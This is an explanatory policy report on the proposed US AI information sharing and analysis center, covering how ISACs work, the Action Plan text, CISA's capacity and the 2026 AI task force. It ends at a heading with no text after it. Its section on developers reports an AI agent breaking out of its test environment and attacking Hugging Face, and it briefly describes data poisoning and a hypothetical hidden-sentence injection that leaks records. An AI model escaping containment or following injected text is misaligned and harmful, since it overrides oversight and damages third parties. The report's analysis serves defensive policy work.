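# The proposed AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC)

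## How information sharing and analysis centers work

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects reports of security threats from companies in one industry, analyzes them and shares the results with its members. Banks, hospitals, retailers and electric utilities each have one. Most ISACs are nonprofits, and most monitor threats around the clock, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Their members govern them, and they are by design not federal bodies, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*. Companies join voluntarily, and an ISAC cannot regulate, inspect or fine them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for security threats involving AI.

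### Why rivals share, and why they hold back

Much of what members exchange consists of indicators. Johnson, Badger and colleagues, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, define an indicator as a technical trace suggesting that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. It might be the internet address of a server that controls malicious software, the subject line of a fraudulent email, or a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Anyone who has the hash can search their own machines for the same file. Members also exchange descriptions of how attackers behave, warnings about security flaws in software, and settings for security tools.

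Attackers often use the same tools against many companies in one industry, so evidence from the first victim can protect the rest. Johnson and colleagues give two invented examples. In the first, a company receives a malicious attachment and posts a copy to its industry's forum. A second company, with better analysts, analyzes the file and posts what it learns about the attacker's servers, which the whole group can use to defend itself. In the second example, a retailer loses millions of card numbers and does not disclose how the thieves got in. Over the following weeks, the same method works on several more retailers.

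A company that shares information about a breach helps other companies but bears the risks itself. *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a 2015 analysis by the Congressional Research Service, reviews the reasons companies give for keeping quiet. A company that admits to a breach may lose customers, and its share price may fall. It may also give competitors knowledge that was expensive to acquire. Its lawyers may worry about privacy law, or about antitrust law because rivals are talking to each other. Competitors can also use what the company shares and give nothing in return, which economists call free riding. The Congressional Research Service found some evidence that companies exaggerate these dangers, but also evidence that fear of them is the main obstacle to sharing.

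Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, put the problem into a simple model. Two firms each stand to lose an amount *L* if attackers break in, and each chooses how much to spend on security, *x*. Each wants to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

expected cost = (probability of a breach × *L*) + *x*

The model represents sharing as a fraction θ between 0 and 1, the portion of its security information that a firm passes to the other. Each firm's chance of a breach depends on its own security spending and on the information it receives. If both firms must share, each spends less and can reach any given level of security more cheaply, so both gain. Security itself may rise or fall, because the firms may keep the savings. Sharing lowers only the recipient's risk, though, so without a requirement to share, each firm does best by taking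 the other's information and withholding its own.

Gordon and colleagues assumed that neither firm profits from the other's breach, but the firms in their model were still tempted to free ride. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) adds rivalry by modeling identical firms that can use a competitor's disclosure to lure away its customers. In such models, firms share nothing without audits or some outside reward.

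ISACs have operated for more than 25 years, so their members must have some incentive to share that the models leave out. Trust and habit seem to be a large part of it. Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's ISAC, told a 2026 conference panel that in the finance center's early days, banks did not want their names on what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The center made sharing easier, and members contributed more once they could see who else was contributing. Anderson also recalled the attacks that Iran-linked hackers launched on US banks in 2012. The hackers knocked out a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as a large institution, and other members sent staff to help it restart. These stories come from an ISAC leader, so they probably show the system at its best. The Congressional Research Service records that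 an ISAC for the food industry closed because its members did not share enough.

### One report, from detection to warning

FS-ISAC, the finance industry's center, publishes unusually detailed procedures in its *Operating Rules*, which make it possible to follow a single report through the system. Suppose a bank employee opens an email attachment that installs malicious software, which then contacts a server abroad. The bank's security team notices the odd traffic, isolates the computer and records the sender's address, the subject line, the file's hash and the server's address.

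The bank now decides whether to tell anyone, which FS-ISAC does not require. If it does, it can fill in a form in the center's sharing application, write to the center's analysts or post to a members' email list. Other centers offer similar options. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, also takes reports through secure chat and at regular member meetings.

FS-ISAC's alerts do not name the company that reported an attack unless that company explicitly agrees. Johnson and colleagues point out that people trust anonymous reports less and cannot tell whether two of them describe separate sightings of an attack or repeat the same one. A center can reduce these problems because the reporting company is anonymous only to the other members. FS-ISAC's systems check who sent each submission, so its staff should be able to tell separate sightings apart.

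Software then pulls the indicators out of the report and compares them with earlier reports and with commercial databases that FS-ISAC subscribes to. Security people call this enrichment. The server's address is much more useful to a reader if three other banks reported it last month, or if a database links it to a known criminal group. According to FS-ISAC's *FAQs*, the system also scores indicators by how much confidence they deserve, and analysts look for connections between reports. The analysts' judgment matters because a member that blocks a legitimate service on the center's mistaken advice can cut off its own customers.

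Each alert carries a color label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which tells recipients how far they may pass it on. The source of the information chooses the label. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the standard, and the current version in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has four labels and one stricter variant:

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
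|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

FS-ISAC treats a report without a label as AMBER. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), published by Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), allows an ISAC's managers to pass AMBER information to the members if the source sent it to the ISAC, although a literal reading of AMBER would seem to forbid this. An ordinary member who receives the information may not pass it to another member, and the managers need the source's permission to share AMBER+STRICT information with members.

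CISA also warns that the labels have no legal force of their own. A bank must follow them because of its membership agreement with FS-ISAC, which includes the operating rules and restricts what former members may do with AMBER and RED material. The labels' meanings also vary slightly between organizations. FS-ISAC lets a member show AMBER material to an outside security contractor that has promised confidentiality, whereas CISA tells a company in that position to ask the source first. A new center would have to settle such details before its members could rely on the labels.

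The alert then goes out to the members. Some read it and search their mail and network records by hand. Others subscribe to an automated feed in a standard format that their security software can read, so a firewall can block the server without anyone retyping its address. A member that finds the same file on its own machines may discover a second server and report that too. This works only if the recipient has the staff and tools to act. After the theft of card data from the retailer Target in 2013, the broad outline of the attack was widely known, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Home Depot was still breached in a similar attack through a supplier.

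During a large incident, the center also hosts live discussion. FS-ISAC's *Incident Response* page describes AMBER chat channels open to every member and private RED channels for the attacked companies. Victims can speak more freely in the private channels, and some share their indicators only with each other.

FS-ISAC shares a member's information with government partners only with that member's explicit permission. It has two liaisons at CISA, who help bring official warnings to members. It also keeps financial regulators out of its channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for tasks such as protecting the regulator's own systems. A bank that tells its peers about a break-in has therefore not told its supervisor, though other laws may require it to do so separately. A court can still order a member or the center to hand over documents. To avoid antitrust problems, the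 rules also bar members from discussing prices or business plans and from organizing a boycott of a supplier.

If the attack could spread beyond banking, other industries need to know about it. The National Council of ISACs, which the centers formed in 2003 and which now has 28 member organizations, coordinates this sharing. The council's *About NCI* describes daily and weekly calls between the centers' operations rooms, requests for information from one center to another, and joint exercises. The centers remain separate organizations with their own members and rules.

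### Where the model came from

The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), known as PDD-63, first proposed the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). In it, President Bill Clinton set out to protect the country's critical infrastructure, the systems that the economy and government cannot do without, such as power, banking and telecommunications. Private companies owned much of this infrastructure, and Clinton told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners to create an ISAC and left its design to them. The directive offers the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a possible model because it is an expert body that gathers statistics, spots patterns and works closely with people outside the federal government. The ISAC would have no regulatory or law enforcement role. A separate center at the FBI would investigate attacks and issue the government's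 warnings.

PDD-63 describes a single private center for all of industry, but companies formed separate centers for each sector, the first in 1999. Nineteen large technology companies announced theirs in January 2001 (Gal-Or and Ghose, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, 2005). Organizing by sector made sense because companies in the same line of business run similar systems and attract the same attackers, but it also means that the members who can help each other most are often direct competitors. Some centers serve other groups, such as the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments.

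President Barack Obama extended the model beyond industry sectors in Executive Order 13691, *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015). The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to encourage "information sharing and analysis organizations" (ISAOs), which may form around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a response to a particular new threat. ISAOs may be nonprofits or businesses, and they may mix public and private members. The order also called for a nongovernmental body to write voluntary standards for them, and it gave agencies no new power to regulate security. Companies that have a technology in common, rather than an industry, can therefore form a sharing group without waiting for the government to recognize them as a sector.

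### Three things people call "AI threats"

An attack on AI targets an AI system or its maker. For example, a thief might break into an AI developer's network and copy a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make the model work. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop article from August 2026, covers a proposal motivated by this danger. Under the proposal, the government would treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers.

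In an attack using AI, the attacker uses AI as a tool against an ordinary target. For example, a criminal might have a chatbot write a thousand convincing emails, each tailored to a different bank employee. In November 2026 a federal task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

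An AI-found software flaw is a weakness in ordinary software that an AI model has discovered, whether or not anyone has tried to exploit it. An example is a mistake in a city's payroll program that would let an outsider log in. Defenders can use AI to look for such flaws too. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a trial in which state and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first.

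These threats put different demands on a sharing center. The bank in the earlier example could report an AI-written email as it would any other, because the message still has a sender and the malware still contacts a server. The bank might never learn that AI was involved. The theft of a model's weights leaves evidence inside a developer or a cloud company, and few other organizations have anything comparable to protect. A newly found flaw leaves no indicators if nobody has exploited it. The software's maker needs to know first, and a warning that reaches thousands of members before a fix exists could help attackers more than members.

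Debate over the AI-ISAC often fails to distinguish between the stolen weights, the chatbot's emails and the payroll bug. In February 2026, for example, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* described the center's concern as "AI-linked cybersecurity threats", which could refer to any of the three.

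## A new center led by Homeland Security: the case for it and its progress

The official proposal for an AI-ISAC is a single sentence in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The center would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the country's critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models for national security risks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates federal cybersecurity policy.

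### The text of the recommendation

The two paragraphs before that sentence give the reasons for it. The first is about AI as a tool for both attackers and defenders. Models will help both as they get better at writing code, but many owners of critical infrastructure have little money to keep up. The second is about attacks on AI systems themselves. A utility that uses AI in its operations gives attackers a new target. They might add bad examples to the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or feed the model inputs designed to fool it.

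So the White House had in mind both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. The phrase "AI-security threat information" fits attacks on AI better, though, and the AI systems under discussion are the ones that utilities, banks and hospitals use. This part of the plan does not mention the companies that build the models, but most later descriptions of the center give them a central role. In February 2026, for example, Cybersecurity Dive described a center "for the AI industry". The plan's wording could support either a forum where power companies share information about the AI they have bought or one where AI developers share information about spies in their networks, though the two would be quite different.

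Several nearby recommendations also concern AI threats, and some of them overlap with the AI-ISAC:

| Recommendation | Who would lead |
|---|---|
| Create an AI-ISAC | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director |
| Give companies guidance on fixing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security |
| Pass AI vulnerabilities that federal agencies know about to companies, "as appropriate" | No agency named |
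| Bring AI into the standards and tools that incident response teams use | The National Institute of Standards and Technology, including CAISI |
| Add AI to CISA's playbooks for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities | No agency named |
| Encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities | The Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence |

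The White House wanted to share vulnerabilities that agencies already know about through "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms" and threat information through a new center. The plan does not explain how the two kinds of information differ, and the boundary between them is unclear. If CAISI found a way to trick a popular model into leaking its users' data, that would be a vulnerability known to a federal agency, so it would go through the existing channels. Once criminals started using the trick, it would also be threat information, and the AI-ISAC would presumably want it too.

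The sentence doesn't specify who may join, who pays, which threats the center would cover or when it should open. "Led by DHS" also has two plausible meanings. In July 2025, Cybersecurity Dive took it to mean that Homeland Security would create and run the center, which would depart from the usual member-governed model. Homeland Security might instead bring the founders together, pay some early bills and then hand the center over, which would be closer to Clinton's approach in 1998.

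Who runs the center affects what members would be willing to report. FS-ISAC needs a member's permission before it shares that member's report with government partners. If Homeland Security ran the AI-ISAC, the government would have the information from the start and could at most promise not to share it with other agencies.

Nobody has to carry out the recommendation. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals. However, the three officials who signed the plan's introduction said its goals were for "near-term execution", which suggests they expected agencies to start soon.

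### The argument for a new center

Supporters could argue that the center is needed because nearly every sector now uses AI. Banks use it to detect fraud, grid operators use it to predict equipment failures, and programmers use it to write the software that everyone else runs. Only a few companies build the underlying models, so a weakness in one model exposes thousands of organizations that may have nothing else in common. Most existing centers cover only one industry. The developers know the models best, but they have no single official place to warn one another or the government, which could quickly pass a warning on to everyone else.

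A hypothetical attack shows what the new center might add. A bank and a water utility use the same model, the bank to sort customer emails and the utility to sort repair requests. An attacker discovers that a sentence hidden in an incoming message makes the model forward private records. The bank reports this to FS-ISAC, and the utility reports it to the water sector's center. Each center now knows of only one incident and may have no malicious file or server address to share. The model's developer might be able to find the same hidden sentence in messages to twenty other customers. If developers and infrastructure operators belonged to one center, the developer could warn all the other members at once.

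Most of the outside support that is easy to find comes from policy organizations. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* lists the AI-ISAC among the plan's security measures, as a way to improve visibility into AI-related threats across sectors. The American Enterprise Institute's commentary *AI in the Cyber Trenches* welcomes the prospect of a "united front" of government and industry. Both endorsements are brief, and neither sets out a design for the center.

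Two other groups argue at greater length for related ideas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) argues for treating AI as critical infrastructure and building federal capacity to share threat information. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argues that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up, and that the current arrangements are inadequate.

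The White House had also asked the public for ideas before it wrote the plan. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support, submitted its *FMF Response* (2025) on March 14, four months before the plan came out. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy submitted its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) the same day. These responses may have influenced the plan, but they came too early to count as endorsements of its proposal.

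#### Does a technology that every sector uses need its own center?

AI's spread across sectors does not by itself justify a new center, because the same reasoning would justify one each for email, operating systems and cloud computing. Sector centers have dealt with attacks on all of these for years.

Americans for Responsible Innovation offers two better reasons to think AI is different. The first is that so few companies supply the models that one model's flaws can carry over into all the software built on it. But cloud computing is concentrated too, so concentration alone does not show that AI is different. The second is that some attacks exploit features that ordinary software does not have. An attacker who poisons a model's training data, for example, may never touch the victim's network. A bank's security team would have trouble recognizing such an attack, and the financial sector's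 center might have nobody who could help.

Both reasons apply to attacks on AI and to model vulnerabilities. They apply much less to attacks that use AI, which FS-ISAC can mostly handle like other attacks. An AI developer might have useful information, such as which account produced a fraudulent email, but could share it with FS-ISAC directly. The cross-sector argument therefore supports a more specialized center than the one officials and reporters usually describe.

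#### Is there really a gap?

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first such center to serve a technology rather than a sector. Supporters can fairly call the lack of one a gap in the system, but it is less obvious that a federal agency needs to fill it. IT-ISAC has objected that industry already shares information on these threats and that the government should make better use of existing structures. Obama's 2015 order on information sharing organizations also lets companies with a common technology form their own group.

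A technology center would also lose the main advantage of organizing by sector, which is that members have similar systems and attackers. A hospital, a chipmaker and an AI developer have much less in common. The hospital would probably have little use for a detailed account of how spies tried to reach a developer's model weights.

A related argument is that no federal agency is responsible for AI, which is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors the government recognizes. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that, as a result, no agency is in charge of studying new risks to data centers, coordinating with the industry or leading the response to an attack.

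Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. It relies on a CISA framework that sets four tests for a new sector: its parts must serve a common function, losing them must do severe damage, existing arrangements must fail to manage the risks, and coordination must bring real benefits. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the group's report, told Johnson that CISA was the best choice to lead because of its legal mission, its work with eight existing sectors and its experience with problems that cross industries. This is probably also the best argument for putting Homeland Security in charge of an AI-ISAC, although Maksimov was talking about the sector as a whole.

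A sector designation and a sharing center could each exist without the other. Designation would give the AI industry a lead agency and access to federal services, including incident response and threat intelligence, but it would not supply members willing to share information. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official whom Johnson also interviewed, thought that an existing sector such as IT might end up covering the most advanced models. He noted that space and cloud computing companies have made similar requests for recognition. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead on AI security.

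#### Would developers use the channel?

Nextgov describes the AI-ISAC as a formal channel through which companies and agencies could quickly share threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports. Events in 2026 suggest that developers would benefit from one. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, broke out of its testing environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. Independent researchers found some of them first.

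With faster warnings, other developers could have checked their own test environments for the weakness that let one company's agent escape, and platforms like Hugging Face could have watched for similar traffic.

But the lack of a channel may explain little of the delays, since a company that wants to tell its competitors about an embarrassing failure can call them. In economic models of information sharing, companies withhold such news unless something rewards or compels them to share it, and a voluntary center does neither by itself. FS-ISAC's history suggests that trust can grow over years and make companies more willing to share. There are fewer frontier AI developers than banks, so they may get to know each other more easily, but they also compete fiercely, and an account of how an agent escaped could reveal how a company trains and tests its models.

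The supporters' most convincing argument seems to be the one about model flaws that affect many sectors at once. A center would miss most of the benefit of sharing information about these flaws unless both AI developers and infrastructure operators took part.

### Andersen's draft memo

The most detailed official account of the project came on February 3, 2026, from Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity. He spoke at a Washington event held by the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and then took questions from reporters.

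Andersen said the proposal was "a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through," according to Nextgov. Cybersecurity Dive described it as a draft implementation memo in the interagency process, in which agencies with a stake in a proposal comment on it before anyone approves it. Six months after the Action Plan, the government had not yet chosen a design. Andersen said officials wanted to consider "a couple of different options," but he did not describe them and could not give a timeline.

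Andersen told reporters that the most important thing was to find the right balance "between government and industry leadership". The White House had appeared to settle that question in July 2025, when it wrote that Homeland Security would lead the center. Andersen's answer suggests that the question had reopened, or perhaps that officials had never read "led by DHS" as strictly as it sounds.

News outlets reported another of Andersen's points differently. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that industry would not feel a need to build "a separate, parallel group" later. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* described nearly the opposite concern, that the government would set up something parallel to what industry was already doing. Nextgov similarly reported that Andersen was worried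 about accidentally duplicating private efforts.

Andersen could easily have meant both, but the two worries lead to different decisions. If the danger is that industry will proceed without the government, officials should move quickly and offer companies something attractive. To avoid duplication, they should first look at what companies already have, and they may find that the government needs to build very little.

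While the memo was pending, other bodies began to take up parts of the work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Members introduced the bill on June 18 and the committee advanced it a week later, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). One of the center's duties would be to "support the exchange of information" between private organizations and federal agencies to reduce AI risks (House Science Committee, 2026).

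That duty comes close to the half of an AI-ISAC's job that connects companies with the government. But it would belong to the Commerce Department, and the clause does not require a center where companies share information with each other. The bill would need to pass both chambers and get the president's signature to become law.

In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under Executive Order 14409. It brings together AI developers and providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for its own exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). It is unclear what Andersen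 meant by a parallel group, but by late summer there was a good chance that there would be one.

### Whether CISA could run it

Homeland Security would presumably give the job to CISA, its cybersecurity agency, whose official described the memo. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. The president's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time jobs, about a quarter of the remaining staff.

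Some of the losses would directly affect an AI-ISAC. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not hired a replacement when Axios published its article. CISA was also not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in June 2026 White House officials were still discussing whether to let CISA use the model to scan federal networks. An agency that cannot test the leading models itself would struggle to judge what developers tell it about them.

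An unnamed industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom at CISA to share threat intelligence with. This may matter more for an AI-ISAC than the budget does. These centers rely heavily on members knowing the people they share information with, and a company with no familiar contact at CISA has less reason to send it anything sensitive. Another unnamed source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game" in the government's response to Mythos. Michael Daniel, the White House cyber coordinator under Obama, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take its usual part in such discussions.

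*Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported in November that CISA has also cut back on the help it gives infrastructure operators. The Action Plan's sentence was supposed to serve these operators.

The staff cuts at CISA may matter less to the project than they seem to. An ISAC's members normally supply most of its information and much of its money, so Homeland Security could lead the founding of one with a small team. Some experts told Axios that they had doubts about how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts, which suggests that restoring its old staff would not be enough. Andersen, who had presented the AI-ISAC in February, later became the agency's acting director, so at least one person at the top knows the project well.

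The agency has also started hiring again. Its leaders first told staff that they would fill more than 300 jobs. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by late November, Andersen counted roughly 400 candidates in the hiring or security clearance process and planned at least 600 more hires. If all of them join, CISA will gain more people than the budget proposed to cut. The new staff will need time to build relationships with companies, and Andersen's figures don't show how many of them would work on AI.

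CISA's leadership was unsettled too. The president's nominee for director, the Palantir security executive Michael LoSapio, avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities before a Senate committee on November 19 (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). Sabin found opposition to LoSapio in both parties.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, one of Homeland Security's two partners in the Action Plan, was in a similar position. The office had shrunk by the time its director, Sean Cairncross, left in November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over until the Senate could confirm a successor.

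### The AI task force and the state of the project

Clayton was already leading the administration's main effort on AI risk, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force that President Donald Trump announced on October 4, 2026. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that its job includes "coordinat[ing] the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure organizations and civil society groups. An AI-ISAC would need to bring together the first two of these groups. CISA normally coordinates with infrastructure operators, but the announcement did not mention it.

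A month later, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without CISA the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. CISA's absence from public statements suggests that it was no longer the obvious agency for a company to call, although the Action Plan had implicitly put it in charge of sharing AI threat information. The absence does not prove that the White House excluded CISA, since its staff may well have contributed in private.

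The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to do its work. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science and technology advisers. One of the study's three subjects is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure; the others are biosecurity and the control of AI models. The task force also told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

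Task force members discussed reporting again when they met on November 12, according to an administration statement covered by Reuters. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to get critical infrastructure companies to report vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences".

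Both lines of work could help an AI-ISAC. A center could compare developers' reports much more easily if they all described incidents in the same format, and legal protection would remove one of the reasons companies give for not reporting incidents. But the task force could do both without a center. Developers could send standardized reports straight to an agency, which could decide which companies to warn. An ISAC would let companies hear from each other without waiting for the government to pass information on. Reuters did not mention the AI-ISAC in its account of the meeting.

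The task force was discussing legal protection as the 2015 information-sharing law, which already provided some, was due to expire in December 2026. Among other things, the law protects companies that monitor their networks for attacks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance rules. Without it, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". A lapse would affect every sharing center, but a new one would suffer more than most because it would be recruiting companies just as the legal risk of sharing rose.

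As of early December 2026, the AI-ISAC consists of a recommendation and, as far as is publicly known, a draft memo. A search of news coverage found no announcement that the center had opened, and no budget line, member list or bill to create it, though budget papers or congressional testimony may contain details that reporters missed. The search also found no statement that the administration had dropped the idea. Andersen's February remarks remain the latest detailed official statement about the center. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, a little over a year after those remarks.

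## Using the centers that already exist in finance and IT

IT-ISAC wants the government to use the existing centers instead of creating a new one. It gave its reasons in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a 2025 response to the Action Plan.

### The objection

IT-ISAC compares AI with other methods that attackers use, such as fraudulent emails, custom malware and "living off the land", which means attacking a network with the administrative tools already installed on it. None of these methods has its own ISAC. IT-ISAC sees AI as another such method, and a center's job is to look at every threat its members face and tell them which to deal with first. A center that covered only AI could warn a hospital about AI-written emails, but it would struggle to say whether the hospital should worry more about those emails or an unpatched server.

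The other main argument is that the channels for sharing intelligence already exist. According to IT-ISAC, agencies have trusted ways to send sensitive intelligence to ISACs, and ISACs have ways to send their own back. If the government knows about an AI threat, nothing stops it from sharing what it knows today. One channel is CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes threat indicators between computers. A company can use it through a participating ISAC instead of dealing with the agency directly, according to CISA's *Other Ways to Connect to the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)*. IT-ISAC also offers members indicators from Homeland Security that they can pull into their own security tools, according to its *Membership Brochure*.

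The argument about channels is hard to rebut if agencies are the ones withholding information. An agency that doesn't share intelligence because doing so would expose a secret source, or because nobody has time to write it up for companies, would have the same reasons not to share it with an AI-ISAC. But some of the most useful information, such as how a thief got into a developer's network, starts with companies, and the government may never have seen it. Better use of federal channels would not help much in sharing that information.

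IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because a new center might compete with it for members and the government's attention. But its worry about duplicating private work is not only self-serving, since Andersen, the CISA official, shared it.

### Two centers of very different sizes

The existing finance and IT centers differ greatly in what they could take on. FS-ISAC's 2024 tax return lists 113 employees and more than 5,000 members, according to Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc*. IT-ISAC has no employees. It pays a management company, Conrad Inc., to run it, according to Siviq's *Information Technology-Information Sharing and Analysis Center Inc*. Conrad belongs to IT-ISAC's executive director, Scott Algeier, and its $1.26 million fee made up most of the center's spending in 2024. Algeier told HostingAdvice that IT-ISAC had more than 140 members.

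| | FS-ISAC | IT-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1999 | 2000, operating from 2001 |
| Legal form | Nonprofit business league, incorporated in Delaware | Nonprofit business league, incorporated in Virginia |
| Members | More than 5,000, mostly financial firms | More than 140 companies |
| Annual dues | Vary with a firm's size and risk, in nine tiers | $3,000 (Bronze), $8,000 (Silver) or $25,000 (Gold) |
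| Staff | 113 employees | A management company |
| Revenue in 2024 | $50.9 million | $1.7 million |
| Who chooses the board | Members in the top five tiers | Gold members get two seats each; all members together elect one director |

According to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023), the center bases a firm's dues on its exposure to cyber risk, which it judges by criteria such as assets, revenue and the number of customers whose trades the firm clears. Smaller firms get less for their money. The largest members have unlimited logins to the center's intelligence platform, while members in one of the lower tiers get ten each and pay extra for automated feeds, according to FS-ISAC's list of benefits. Security chiefs from the larger firms also have their own confidential monthly meeting. Besides banks and insurers, FS-ISAC admits some of their suppliers, including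 companies that provide back-office systems.

The finance center's revenue grew from $5.2 million in 2012 to almost ten times that in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*. Nearly all of the 2024 revenue came from its services, and it reported no donations or grants. IT-ISAC has grown too, from about $330,000 in 2012, according to ProPublica's *Information Technology Information Sharing Analysis Center Inc*, but its whole budget would still pay for only a handful of specialists in AI security. It would need more money if the government wanted it to do the AI-ISAC's job.

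#### Who can join IT-ISAC

Only private organizations can join IT-ISAC, although it invites government officials to webinars and other events. It accepts foreign companies after a review but turns away applicants from some countries. Developers that would hesitate to discuss a break-in with officials present might prefer a center without government members to one led by Homeland Security.

IT-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* opens the center to companies that sell information technology or offer online services, and to any others the board considers appropriate. The board has used that freedom broadly. Of the 26 companies with directors on a 2024 IT-ISAC list, nine are in food, farming or cold storage, including Cargill, Tyson Foods and PepsiCo. IT-ISAC's flyer *Special Interest Groups* describes the Food and Ag-ISAC as "An IT-ISAC Community". The food industry's earlier ISAC had closed, so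 IT-ISAC has some experience of hosting an industry that could not keep its own center going.

#### What happens to a member's report

A member that sends IT-ISAC a report marks it as attributable or anonymous, and IT-ISAC treats an unmarked report as anonymous. The member also chooses whether the center may publish the report, share it only with members, or let only its own analysts use it to study trends. If the member doesn't choose, the report counts as non-confidential, which is less safe than FS-ISAC's default of AMBER.

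IT-ISAC normally has to offer members' reports to all members on equal terms. It may delay a report to some members, or withhold it from them, if it decides that disclosure could cause substantial harm. A member that receives confidential material can show it to customers, suppliers and business partners who sign a confidentiality agreement.

A frontier developer's lawyers would probably object to some of these terms. The duty to protect confidential material lasts only two years from the day it arrives. If the center leaks a member's secrets, it owes at most twice that member's annual dues, or $50,000 for a Gold member. These terms may be adequate for a list of malicious addresses, which is out of date within weeks. A description of how a company guards its model weights could be useful to a thief for much longer, and leaking it could cost the company far more than $50,000. A new center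 might need a similar cap, because few nonprofits could afford to cover losses that large, but it could write its confidentiality rules to suit such material.

### The AI work they already do

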